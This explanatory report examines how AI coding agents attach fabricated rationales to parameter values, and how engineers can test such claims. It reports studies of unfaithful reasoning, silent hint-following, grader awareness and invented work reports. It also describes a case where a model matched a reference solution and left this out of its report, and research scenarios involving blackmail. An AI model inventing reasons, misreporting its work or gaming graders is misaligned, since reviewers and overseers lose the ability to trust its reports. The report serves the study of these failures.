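# Fabricated rationales for parameter choices in AI-generated engineering work

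## What is a fabricated rationale, and how does it differ from an arbitrary choice?

A fabricated rationale is a stated reason that describes a basis the choice never had. It may cite a measurement nobody made or name a cause that played no part in the choice. People have always written such reasons, but this report covers the ones AI systems write when they produce software and other engineering work. A single task can require many small numerical decisions, and the system often attaches a reason to each.

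The systems in question are coding agents, which are language models that work in a loop. They read and write files, run commands and tests, look at the results, and continue until they reach their goal or a stopping condition. *The End of Code Review* (2026) lists OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub Copilot among the examples. A comment that cites a measurement is more believable from a coding agent than from a system that only completes text, because the agent can run commands and so could have taken the measurement.

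A parameter is a specific value or option fixed in code, configuration or a design, such as how long to wait, how often to retry or how much deviation to allow. *Hardcoded Config Values*, an entry in an online catalogue of patterns in AI-written code, gives typical examples, including a download timeout of 30, a chunk size of 8,192 and three retry attempts. The catalogue counts 68 places with fallback numbers of this sort in one module of one project. True constants, such as the 1,000 milliseconds in a second, are different because nobody chose them and no installation of the software could need another value.

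The reason for a parameter value may appear in a comment beside it, the commit message (a short note saved with each change), the design document, the agent's chat reply, or the pull request (a proposed code change submitted for review before it is merged). GitHub's *About pull requests* lists a reviewable history of "what changed and why" among the benefits of pull requests. AI systems now write many of these texts too. In *GADR* (2026), a study with five student groups, an AI system wrote records of design decisions from meeting transcripts. It sometimes recorded tentative discussion as accepted decisions or added unsupported details from outside material. Readers could check those records against the transcripts, but a one-line comment beside a number usually has no source to check it against.

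### A timeout and its comment

In an invented example used throughout, an agent writes code for an online shop to call a payment company's API, the interface through which one program requests services from another. The agent sets a timeout of 30 seconds and adds the comment "3x the p99 latency of the payment API".

A timeout is the longest a program will wait for a reply before giving up. Latency is the time a request takes, and p99 latency is the time within which 99% of requests finish. If the p99 is 10 seconds, one request in a hundred takes longer, and tripling that figure leaves room for periods when requests are slower than usual. So the agent claims in its comment both that the p99 is about 10 seconds and that it got the 30-second timeout from that figure.

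The comment sounds right because engineers do set timeouts in roughly this way. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, advises starting from an acceptable rate of false timeouts, in which the client abandons a request that was only slow. If that rate is 0.1%, the engineer sets the timeout to the service's p99.9 latency. For calls over the internet, Amazon's engineers add an allowance for the worst reasonable network delay. Multiplying a percentile by three is a cruder version of the same idea. A timeout that is too long ties up memory and connections, while one that is too short causes needless retries, which can turn a small slowdown into a complete outage.

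In the honest version of the example, the agent opened a log, found a p99 of 10 seconds and multiplied by three to get 30. In the fabricated version, nobody measured anything, and the agent wrote 30 and then made up a derivation for it. The two versions of the file are identical.

### Supported and faithful

Whether the comment is supported is easily confused with whether it is faithful. It is supported if the facts it cites exist and justify the value, and faithful if it names what actually led the model to the value.

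Researchers were arguing about faithfulness before coding agents existed. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. The paper warns that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting an explanation, because such a judgment measures only plausibility. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) similarly argues that an AI system could predict a person's choice and explain it persuasively without the explanation reflecting what led to the choice. The same could happen when a model explains its own choice.

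*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a demanding definition of a faithful explanation, which must identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they combined to guide the decision. The definition was written for chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes out before its answer, but it also applies to a code comment. The paper also asks that the reasoning be sound, though not strictly, because a model can itself reason badly. For parameters, it is better to leave soundness out of the definition, because an engineer can check logs and documents to see whether a reason is supported, but not to settle whether the model actually chose the value for that reason.

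The timeout comment can fall into any of four combinations.

| Supported? | Faithful? | What happened | The comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The agent read a p99 of 10 seconds in the payment API's log and tripled it. | "3x the p99 latency of the payment API (10 s, see log)" |
| Yes | No | The agent wrote 30 because it is a familiar timeout. The log does show 10 seconds, but had no influence on the choice. | "Set to 3x the p99 latency of the payment API" |
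| No | Yes | The agent read 10 seconds in the log of a different service by mistake, and tripled that. | "3x the p99 latency of the payment API (10 s)" |
| No | No | The agent wrote 30 because it is a familiar timeout. Nobody measured the latency. | "3x the p99 latency of the payment API" |

Both unfaithful comments are fabricated rationales, even the one whose facts happen to be true, because each gives a reason for the value that was not the actual reason. The comment drawn from the wrong log is an ordinary mistake because its stated reason was the actual one. A reviewer who opens the right log can correct both the comment and the number.

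A reason can be true without being the model's own, as one documented case shows. Barez and colleagues recount work by Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. Part of the computation resembled a lookup table for sums of nearby numbers. When asked how it got the answer, the model produced a description of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That method is valid, but the description omitted the lookup. Because arithmetic is very different from choosing a timeout, the case establishes only that a model can give a true reason that is not its own. How often this happens with parameters is poorly measured.

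A reader can often tell whether a stated reason is correct but not whether it led to the choice. *Defensive-choice-with-justifying-comment*, a note in the same catalogue of AI-written code, quotes a comment explaining that the code uses a field type named TAG instead of one named TEXT "for Valkey compatibility". Valkey, a data store, supports TEXT, so the comment is unsupported. But a reader can't tell from the comment whether the model chose TAG because of a mistaken belief about Valkey, in which case the reason was wrong but real, or wrote TAG first and justified it afterwards.

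Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An agent might see 10 seconds in a log and choose 30 partly because it is a familiar number. Its comment about the p99 would then be incomplete, which is a much smaller fault than inventing a reason.

### A true reason that arrives late

Suppose the agent writes 30 because the number is familiar, then opens the log, finds a p99 of 10 seconds, and keeps the value. Would a comment citing the p99 now be honest?

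*The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) distinguishes "causal" from "explanatory" faithfulness. Causal faithfulness requires that the model's answer depend on the stated reasoning, so the reasoning has to come first. Explanatory faithfulness requires only that the explanation reflect how the model decided, so a reason written afterwards can still meet it. Suppose an agent sets a timeout to 30 seconds and then finds in a log that the p99 is 10 seconds. It can truthfully write "30 s; p99 is 10 s, so this leaves room", which describes a check, but not "Set to 3x the p99", which describes a derivation that never took place. If a p99 of 40 seconds would have made the agent raise the timeout, then the log did influence the final value, because the agent kept 30 seconds after checking it.

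Human engineers have defended tidying the record of how a design was made. In the 1980s paper *A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It*, Parnas and Clements argued that no software project is ever designed in a fully rational order, but that designers should still write the documents a rational process would have produced. Readers want to understand the program and have little interest in how it was discovered. Mathematicians do the same when they publish a cleaner proof than the one they first found.

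Parnas and Clements let a designer rearrange the order of events for the reader's sake, but not invent reasons or evidence. They record the alternatives they rejected, and why. They also describe almost exactly the present problem. An engineer inherits a constant in an equation, asks for its derivation, and finds that there is none or that it is invalid. On pressing further, the engineer learns that someone chose the value "because it works". Parnas and Clements promise that their own documents will "record the honest reason" for such a decision, so that no maintainer imagines a deep one.

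### Arbitrary values, magic numbers and guesses

Many parameters have no single right value. An arbitrary choice is a value picked from a range of acceptable ones without a specific reason for preferring it. For example, if p99 latency is 10 seconds, timeouts of 25, 30 and 35 seconds would probably all work, and it is fine to choose 30 because it is a round number.

Internet standards allow the same freedom. *Computing TCP's Retransmission Timer* (Paxson, 2011) specifies how long a computer using TCP, the protocol that resends lost data, should wait before resending when it has not yet measured the round-trip time. The recommended starting value is 1 second, down from 3 in the previous version, and an appendix discusses this change in the lower bound. Implementers may still use 3 seconds or any other value above 1, so they can choose 2.5 without explaining why.

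The range does need justification, however, because someone who calls a value arbitrary is still claiming that nearby values would work as well, and that claim can be false. Three retries is often a harmless choice for a single program, but Amazon Builders' Library describes a chain of five services, each retrying three times, with a database at the end. When the database starts to fail, the retries multiply at every layer and increase its load 243-fold.

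The fault in a fabricated rationale is therefore in the claim about why the value was chosen. The 30 seconds may still be a good timeout. A wrong value is a separate defect, and it can come with a true reason. *Hardcoded Config Values* describes code that always requested up to 64,000 tokens (fragments of words) of output from an Anthropic model because that was the model's real maximum. The reason was true, but the value was wrong when the same code went through OpenRouter, an intermediary that reserves credit for the full amount in advance. Users with small balances got an error message, although the replies would have run to a few hundred tokens at most.

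A magic number is an unexplained value in code, such as a 30 with no name or comment. In *What is the quality of software that AI writes?*, a developer working mostly in Python with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 reports that the agent can hardwire unexplained "magic constants" instead of giving them meaningful names. A name like PAYMENT_TIMEOUT_SECONDS shows what the 30 is, but not why it is 30. A reader who sees a magic number knows that the reason is missing and can look for it, but an invented reason removes the motive to look.

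A guess can also be honestly labeled, for instance "30 s: round number, not measured". The catalogue includes a real example, a half-second pause in AI-written code with the comment "hope discovery completes". The pause is weak engineering, and the catalogue recommends removing the uncertainty from the code. But the comment is hard to fault as a rationale, because anyone who reads it knows that the half second was not based on a measurement.

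### What a rationale is for

A rationale helps the next engineer decide when to change a value. With "3x the p99 latency", they can recalculate the timeout when the latency changes. If the payment API's p99 falls to 2 seconds, the timeout can come down to 6, and if the p99 rises to 20, the timeout should go up to 60. A false comment misleads that engineer, whereas if the comment is "round number, not measured", they know the value can be changed as soon as someone has better information.

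Aviation has a well-known example of a number explained by the wrong reason. Aircraft structures must withstand 1.5 times the limit load, which is roughly the greatest load that designers expect in service. A common explanation is that early engineers got 1.5 by dividing the stress at which an aluminum alloy breaks by the stress at which it permanently deforms. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen reject this in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, because the U.S. Air Corps had already adopted 1.5 for tail loads when it began using the alloy. They find no single origin for the value, which evolved as aircraft designed to about that margin flew safely. The alloy's ratio is near 1.5, so in their words the factor was "supported by, but was not the result of" the aluminum. In the terms used above, the popular explanation is partly supported but not faithful.

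The difference affects which factor an engineer can justify. If the factor came from aluminum's ratio, a designer using a steel with a ratio of 1.3 could argue for a factor of 1.3. But the factor exists to cover unexpected loads, excessive bending and parts that come out slightly thin, and changing the metal doesn't remove those risks.

Spacecraft often use 1.4, whose origin is clearer. According to Zipay and colleagues, the figure came from a study for the booster of the X-20 Dyna-Soar, a planned spaceplane. The engineers intended it only for that booster, and only with a second factor of 1.1 against permanent deformation. NASA programs later accepted the 1.4 with the second factor cut to 1.0, and relied on other safeguards, such as adjusting the flight software on launch day to limit loads. A useful rationale for the 1.4 would have to include both of the engineers' conditions. For the timeout,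 the corresponding details are which API someone measured, when, and under how much traffic.

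## Where do the number and its reason come from?

A coding agent produces a number and the comment beside it the same way, by predicting text one token at a time. It can use a log it has read, but it can also write both without having read one, and nothing in the process requires the comment to describe how the number came about.

At each step, the language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software that runs the model picks one. Suppose that after "timeout =" the model assigns 30 a probability of 0.6, 10 a probability of 0.2 and 60 a probability of 0.1. Most runs will produce 30. A temperature setting controls how strongly the software favors likelier tokens. Near zero, it almost always picks the likeliest one, and at higher settings it picks less likely ones more often.

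### How a model draws a number

A random number is the purest arbitrary choice. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked 18 families of downloadable models for a random integer from 1 up to a limit between 5 and 100. Ansari computed the probability of each integer directly instead of sampling many answers. The calculation multiplies the probabilities of the tokens that spell the integer by the probability that the model stops there. Without that last factor, the 3 at the start of 30 would count as an answer of 3.

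A model with no reason to prefer any integer should spread its probability evenly. Ansari measured the share of probability that would have to move to other integers to make the spread even. In all 15 model families that allowed the comparison, instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, made the spread less even. For one small Google model choosing an integer from 1 to 30, the share rose from 0.135 to 0.966, and the tuned version put nearly all its probability on 17. Discarding unlikely tokens, as sampling software often does, added little to the unevenness, so most of it comes from the model itself.

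The tuned models also almost never chose multiples of 10, while the untuned ones chose them about as often as chance would predict. Engineering code is full of round numbers, so this avoidance must depend on context. The models probably choose numbers that seem typical for the context, such as 17 for a random number and 30 for a timeout. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) argues that models pass on human preferences for certain numbers, but Ansari found that the models' favorites matched human data only for the range 1 to 10, where both models and people prefer 7.

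Graphics programming offers closer evidence on engineering values. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) asked two models to write kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor, for inputs of a stated size. They tested three kinds of kernel at ten sizes, with 20 attempts per size at each of three temperatures. The programmer must choose how many threads, or parallel workers, to group together, and the best number depends on the input. For one kind of kernel, about 80% of the programs used 256 threads, and the same few values dominated at every size and temperature. Explicitly telling the models to optimize for the stated size made no difference.

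The habitual choice of 256 threads was the best setting for a medium-sized softmax, a common calculation in neural networks. For a small softmax, 64 threads was best, but 256 was only 1% slower. For a large one, 1,024 was best, and 256 made the kernel 1.76 times slower.

Models are similarly conservative with hyperparameters, the settings that engineers fix before training a model. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 14 hyperparameters to tune, along with their allowed ranges and the results of its earlier trials. The values it chose varied about an eighth as much as those from random search. Its best error score was 0.9904, barely better than the starting 0.991, while random search reached 0.9873 and the best conventional method 0.9768. But only 1% of the agent's trials ran out of memory, compared with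 56% of the random search trials.

Habitual values can reflect real knowledge. In *Greedy Is a Strong Default*, Li (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 tune 16 settings of an image classifier in three independent runs, and two of the runs ended with identical values for all 16. Both reached 85.8% accuracy, slightly above the best of 30 random trials. None of the agent's attempts failed badly, while 60% of the random ones did. Li treats the agreement between runs as evidence of knowledge, but the accuracy is better evidence, because Redko and colleagues' models also agreed on 256 where that value was wrong.

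Similarly, a 30-second timeout may be common because it has worked for many engineers. If so, "common default" would be a faithful but modest reason for choosing it.

### Numbers already on the page

Nearby text can also shift the probabilities. Psychologists call it anchoring when a number someone has just seen pulls their next estimate toward it. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested 11 models on 100 questions. For 40 of them, the prompt began with an irrelevant number, such as a slot machine stopping on 114, followed by a question such as how much a pelican weighs. For the other 60, the researchers first asked whether the answer was higher or lower than some figure.

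Between 22% and about 61% of the questions showed a clear effect, depending on the model. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, did best. Irrelevant numbers swayed one of them on 5% of questions, compared with 67.5% for a very small model. All these models are now old, and none of the questions involved code.

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work which found that models unsure of an answer are easy to anchor even when the answer is right, while confidently wrong models can resist. A model has little reason to be sure of an arbitrary choice such as a timeout, so a 30 elsewhere in the file could easily determine the value it picks. Copying that 30 may even be sensible, since consistent timeouts are easier to maintain. But then the reason for the value is consistency, and a comment attributing it to p99 latency would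 be a fabrication.

### Which comes first, the value or the reason?

Once the agent has written a timeout of 30 seconds, the model predicts the comment from text that includes that number. "3x the p99 latency" is a likely continuation because engineers write such comments beside timeouts. If the comment also gives a p99 figure, 10 seconds fits and 8 does not, so the timeout determines the supposed measurement. Commit messages and pull request descriptions carry the same risk because they are nearly always written after the value.

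Writing the reason first can constrain the value. After a comment such as "3x the p99 latency (10 s)", the model will very likely write 30. But if the model never opened a log, the 10 also came from its learned patterns, perhaps because tripling it gives a familiar timeout.

Probability theory shows why reversing the order isn't enough. For a value *v* and a reason *r*,

P(*v*) × P(*r* given *v*) = P(*r*) × P(*v* given *r*).

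The probability of a number and a reason appearing together can be calculated starting from either one, so a model that had learned exactly how often each pair occurs in human code would write "30" with "3x the p99" equally often in either order. Real models only approximate these frequencies, so order can matter. Whichever comes first, a measurement can affect them only if the agent runs a command or opens a file and the result is added to the model's context.

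Redko and colleagues' kernel prompts give a weak test of putting the reason first. The version with the explicit size instruction also required each program to open with a comment on the planned optimization and why it should help. The models still favored the same thread counts, but the test is weak because the comment only had to explain the technique, not the number of threads.

In another of their experiments, models searched for the lowest point of an unknown function. The models saw ten random points with their values and proposed five more, always close to the best point so far. In their written reasoning, they justified these choices by citing gradients (the direction and steepness of a slope), even when the prompt told them to use a different method. This reasoning was partly accurate, because the models were searching locally. But they had only the ten values to work from, and in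 one excerpt a model describes trying "slight perturbations" as approximate gradient descent.

A model can also settle on its answer before it writes any reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five small models yes-or-no questions and recorded their activations (the internal numbers a network computes as it processes text) just before the reasoning began. A simple classifier predicted the final answer from these activations. On three of the four tasks, it nearly always scored above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On logic problems, where the reasoning improved accuracy most, it scored between 0.69 and 0.88.

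Cox and colleagues then pushed a model's activations toward the opposite answer while it was reasoning. The answer often flipped, and the reasoning sometimes included a false premise that supported the new answer. In one case, a model stated that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. The fabricated timeout comment is similar, in that an invented fact supports a conclusion that is already fixed. Because the researchers forced the conclusion, the experiment shows that models can invent such facts but doesn't measure how often they do so without intervention.

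The reasoning sometimes affected the answer. When Cox and colleagues replaced it with a misleading version, every model changed more than half its answers on one task, spotting anachronisms. Text that comes before an answer can therefore override a model's earlier inclination. A real log entry in an agent's context might likewise override the parameter value the agent was inclined to choose.

The wording of a reason may not reveal whether it led to the number or was written to justify a number already chosen. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers deliberately trained a model to reason after the fact. They put the correct answer in the prompt and asked for plausible reasoning, but the responses they trained the model on were the same reasoning texts used in ordinary training.

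A model's choice and its stated reason can also come from different habits. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to start five software projects for which Python is a poor fit, such as a low-latency trading platform. Python was the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. When the researchers asked the same models to rank languages for each project, the top recommendation matched the language they used most in only 7 of the 40. These are older models, and choosing a language is a bigger decision than choosing a timeout. Still, when a model justifies its code by describing good practice, it may not have followed that practice.

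### Does stated reasoning reflect the real cause?

Researchers often study whether a model's explanation reflects what caused its answer by planting a cause they can control. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues changed models' answers by adding cues to the prompts, and the models' explanations did not mention the cues. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) found that reasoning models also frequently leave out cues they have used.

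Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) repeated a later version of the experiment on 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*. They chose science questions that each model could usually answer correctly and planted a wrong answer, which appeared in a tag near the question in the simple version and had to be worked out from a rule in the complex version.

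All 11 models followed the simple hint more often than chance, and many did so without acknowledging it. GPT-5.5 gave the planted answer without mentioning the hint 38 percentage points more often than it gave that answer with no hint. For two other models, the difference was 3 points. With the complex hint, most models gave the planted answer without acknowledging the hint about as often as they gave it with no hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed the complex hint often but almost always disclosed this.

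The usual explanation is that a model can copy a simple hint silently but has to write out a long calculation. If so, familiar parameter values are the least protected against fabricated reasons, because a model can write 30 without calculating anything. Finding the p99 of thousands of requests requires calculation, and an agent would normally run a command for it, which leaves a trace. Nobody has tested this explanation for parameters. Encouragingly, models usually mentioned the complex hints even when they could have decoded them silently.

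Reasoning models may explain themselves more faithfully than other models. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier test in which three of them were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, though the test used only one kind of hint. Barez and colleagues sampled 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought and found that about 22% still treat it as a way to understand the model and rely on it for their methods or safety arguments.

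A planted hint is easier to study than a parameter choice because the experimenter knows the cause. When an agent chooses a timeout, researchers don't know the real cause and have to infer it by rerunning the task or changing the fact the agent cited.

### What training rewards

Language models first learn from large amounts of human text, including code. An engineer who wrote the comment "3x the p99 latency" had often looked at a monitoring dashboard, but the code contains only the comment. A model trained on many such files can learn where these comments belong and how they sound without learning to take the measurement first. Engineers also made up some of these comments, and the model can't tell which ones from the text alone.

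Later training can teach a model to rationalize. Dhoot and colleagues ran the simple-hint experiment on successive versions of OLMo-3, whose developers publish its intermediate training stages. After training on example answers, the model followed hints most often but was also most open about it. It would often work out the right answer, point out that it conflicted with the planted one, and describe giving in. After the next stage, which used pairs of answers with one preferred to the other, the model followed hints less often but was less open about it. It tended to build an argument for the planted answer as if it had reached that answer on its own. The final stage, reinforcement learning, didn't restore the openness. The experiment covered only one model family, so other training methods may have different effects.

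Graders are another possible influence. Developers often use language models to score a model's work during training, and a grader that sees only the finished code can't check whether anyone took a measurement. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) suggests that some graders would miss even impossible numbers. In one comparison, four models, three of them versions of Claude, responded to methodological wording in a source but treated impossible statistics almost exactly like valid ones. Letting the models reason first didn't help. The experiment tested how models judge sources rather than code, but a grader with the same weakness would reward "3x the p99 latency" whether or not the figure was real.

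Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, its report on the model's tests and known failures, describes a more direct test of graders' influence. In some of the company's coding exercises, another model grades the behavior being rewarded. In the exercises where this grader was easiest to exploit, Anthropic found signs that Mythos 5 internally represented being graded, mostly without mentioning it.

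To test whether this affected behavior, the researchers compared the model's activations on the phrase "The Assistant is writing code:" with its activations on longer versions about being graded or exploiting a judge. The difference was a direction associated with awareness of a grader. They then suppressed that direction while the model worked on a sample of these exercises, weakly enough that the quality of its output was almost unchanged.

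When writing to users, the model less often flagged minor decisions as judgment calls, advertised its own good conduct, or declared that it had followed instructions. The reward for its behavior also fell. Suppression affected how the model presented its work much more than it affected the solutions.

The first of those habits complicates any plan to have agents label arbitrary choices. A reviewer would want an honest note like "This timeout is a judgment call", but a model may write it partly because graders like it. The label could then appear on choices that had specific reasons, and be missing in ordinary use, where the model showed fewer signs of thinking about a grader. Anthropic measured how often the labels appeared, not whether they were true, and did not count invented measurements. The experiment also used a different version of Mythos 5 from the one Anthropic released.

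Another result from the same card is closer to fabrication. As training went on, the model's written reasoning in these exercises more often cited guidelines or instructions that the task did not contain. Anthropic treated this as a possible sign of grader awareness. Whatever the cause, citing a nonexistent instruction is like justifying a parameter choice with a latency nobody measured.

### How people explain their choices

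People also give sincere reasons that had nothing to do with their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favored the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behavior by inferring a plausible cause, much as an outside observer would. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the textbook method when it explained how it added two numbers, and left out the lookup it had used.

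In a 2005 experiment on choice blindness, Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. People missed most of the swaps and explained choices they hadn't made, sometimes citing features found only in the face they had rejected. A coding agent is in a similar position when it opens a file from an earlier session and has to explain the 30 it finds there, with no record of the choice.

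The comparison has limits. An agent's transcript usually lists every command it ran, so anyone with the transcript can check whether it opened the log, while the shoppers had no record to consult. Unlike the shoppers, a model has also often been trained on thousands of graded attempts at explaining itself, so it may invent reasons partly because training rewarded it for doing so.

When a model writes the comment in the same session as the number, it can still draw on the activations from when it wrote 30, which would be unavailable in a new session. Those activations may contain some information about the choice, but the model doesn't need that information to copy the style of human comments.

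### Does the model know the reason is false?

The transcript often contains evidence that a measurement was invented. If no command in it reads a log, the model has enough information to identify the p99 figure as unfounded. The model may have no comparable evidence that it has misattributed the cause of a choice, since it can have a strong tendency to write 30 without any usable representation of why.

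Anthropic looked for such knowledge with a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into short English descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) explains that one copy of the model turns an activation into a description, and a second copy turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the result is close to the original. For three earlier Claude models, the second copy recovered roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

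In one case in the system card, Mythos 5 described in detail an image that was missing from the conversation. Its reply showed no doubt, but the decoded descriptions repeatedly characterized the content as made up. This resembles citing a latency that nobody measured.

In another case, Mythos 5 was working as a coding agent in a project whose saved history contained the finished reference solution, and nothing in the task forbade looking at it. The model wrote in its reasoning that the task was graded. It chose a name in the code partly to match the reference, and added that the name was reasonably concise. At that point the decoder produced "reasoning that must appear as 'good engineering practice' not just 'matching the grader'". The model's final report to the user presented a clean result and did not mention the reference solution.

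Anthropic takes the decoded text as a sign that the model internally represented its justification as a rationalization, but also warns in the card that these decodings can be hallucinations. They show that the model associates its situation with certain concepts, but don't by themselves show that it is reasoning about or acting on those concepts. In a graded task with the answer in the project history, ideas about graders and appearances might be active regardless of what led to the name.

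Šekrst and Geld's more basic objection is that training checks only whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation, and a description can do that while being wrong about what the activation does. They prefer tests that change the network and check whether its behavior changes as the explanation predicts. In one such test, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced its internal representation of Texas with one of California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

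A similar test of the naming case would suppress the supposed concern with appearances and check whether the justification changed, but the card describes no such test. The omission from the final report is firmer evidence because it is visible without decoding. The model's written reasoning gave matching the reference as a reason for the name, but the user never learned of it.

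## How can one test whether a stated reason is the real one?

To test a stated reason, an engineer can search the session's records for the fact it cites, run the same task many times, or change the cited fact and see whether the parameter value changes. A reason can pass one test and fail another, because the records may support a reason that did not determine the value.

### The evidence check

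An evidence check compares the comment with the files and the full session transcript, including the user's messages and the output of every command. The engineer splits the comment into separate claims and checks each one against these records. If the comment beside a 30-second timeout is "3x the p99 latency of the payment API", the records should include a p99 of about 10 seconds for that API. They may support the claim, contradict it or leave it open.

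Confirming a measurement is easier than ruling one out. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a checker that looks only at the cited events to confirm that an agent called a tool, but searches every recorded tool call before accepting that it didn't. Similarly, one line of log output proves that the agent saw the figure of 10 seconds. To conclude that it never did, the engineer must check the whole session, including anything the user pasted in.

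Researchers disagree about how to judge claims that the records neither support nor contradict. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, counted a claim against the agent if it went beyond what the records established. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can build other agents, counts a final report as unsupported only if the records contradict it. A reported p99 that appears nowhere in the session fails the first rule but would probably pass the second, unless the agent also claimed to have measured it. The first rule is therefore better at catching invented measurements.

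Yang and colleagues applied their rule to 435 reports in which agents described their work to real users, and 162 contained at least one claim that failed. They call these claims "unfaithful", but this report's term is "unsupported", because the researchers checked the claims against the records and not against the causes of the agent's choices. The reports covered every kind of work, not just parameter values.

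Software can do much of the searching. A detector that Yang and colleagues built with GPT-6 Astra found 87% of the failed claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When they simply asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it found 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. In one of the detector's false alarms, an agent had run "npm install" and reported that this generated the file package-lock.json. The researchers accepted the report because the command normally does that, but the detector flagged it because the agent had never checked that the file was there.

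Sometimes the cited fact is real but describes something else. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result came from the previous version. Citing a p99 from before the payment company changed its servers would be the same kind of error. Sometimes the records are too incomplete to decide. The researchers could not classify 56 of the 395 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, because the records did not establish the state of the work.

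Checking the evidence shows only whether it supports the stated reason. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), a paper on AI systems that answer from retrieved documents, counts a citation as faithful only if the document supports the claim and the model relied on it. A transcript can rule out reliance on the log by showing that the agent wrote 30 before opening it. If the agent opened the log first, it may have used the figure there or ignored it.

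### The resampling test

A session shows one value and one reason, but the agent could have produced many others. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) argues that a single piece of reasoning is therefore not enough to explain a model's decision, and that researchers should study the range of reasoning that can follow a prompt.

To apply this to a parameter, the engineer restores the repository to its starting state, runs the task *N* times with the same model and settings, and records the value and the stated reason each time. The share of runs that produce a value *v* is

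share(*v*) = (number of runs that produce *v*) / *N*.

The test takes less compute if one keeps the transcript up to just before the agent writes the timeout and regenerates only what follows. Every run then has the same log output in its context, so any variation comes from the regenerated part.

Running the same task several times shows how much the chosen value varies and whether particular reasons go with particular values. If the agent justifies 30 with "3x the p99" in some runs, "matches the gateway's limit" in others and "industry standard" in the rest, the reasons look interchangeable. This is a warning sign but not proof, since the agent could have had a different real reason each time.

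Getting the same value across repeated runs is weak evidence that the agent reasoned its way to it. If 98 of 100 runs produce 30, the agent may have calculated it each time, or it may strongly favor 30 by default, like the models that grouped 256 threads regardless of input size. Wide variation is easier to interpret, because it means nothing in the task or the log fixed the value.

### The counterfactual test

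In a counterfactual test, the engineer changes the cited fact and leaves the rest of the task alone. The simplest version removes the fact and compares two sets of runs:

effect on *v* = P(*v* | reason present) − P(*v* | reason removed).

Each P is the share of runs that produce *v*. An effect near 1 means the agent almost always needs the fact to choose that value, and an effect near 0 means it chooses the value even without the fact. *Thought Anchors* (2025) uses the same subtraction for sentences within a model's reasoning. In a problem about counting digits in page numbers, one sentence raised the probability of a particular later sentence by 0.39.

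A numerical rule allows a stricter comparison. If the agent claims to have multiplied a measurement *x* by *k*, and the engineer changes the measurement to *x′*, then

predicted shift = *k* × (*x′* − *x*)

actual shift = median value after the edit − median value before it.

The engineer should edit the log rather than the agent's written reasoning, because a hand edit to the reasoning could make a real cause look unimportant. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into models' reasoning in fictional scenarios where the models could threaten to expose someone's secrets. Sentences written by hand or taken from other contexts had little effect on the decision, while sentences the model had generated at that point had much larger effects.

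Removed ideas can also come back later in the reasoning, so Macar and colleagues resampled until an idea stayed out altogether. When they removed statements of self-preservation this way, such as one putting the model's survival first, the decision to blackmail hardly changed. They concluded that these statements were closer to rationalizations than causes.

An edit can accidentally change the task. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) checks for this. The researchers rewrote code elsewhere in a repository to follow a secure or an insecure pattern, then attacked each version to confirm that the vulnerability under study was still there. In the timeout case, the engineer would make sure that every file mentioning the payment API's latency agrees with the edited log. Otherwise the agent may react to the contradiction instead of the new figure.

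The result also needs an unedited baseline. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) show this in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, using models that answer questions from retrieved passages and cite one passage per sentence. They copied four words of a model's answer into a passage it had not cited and asked again. On one set of questions, 52 of 371 citations moved to the altered passage, and none had pointed there before. When they instead altered passages that the model had already cited for another sentence, it cited 79% to 90% of them afterwards. Those high rates are not evidence that the edit attracted citations, because the model had cited all of these passages before it.

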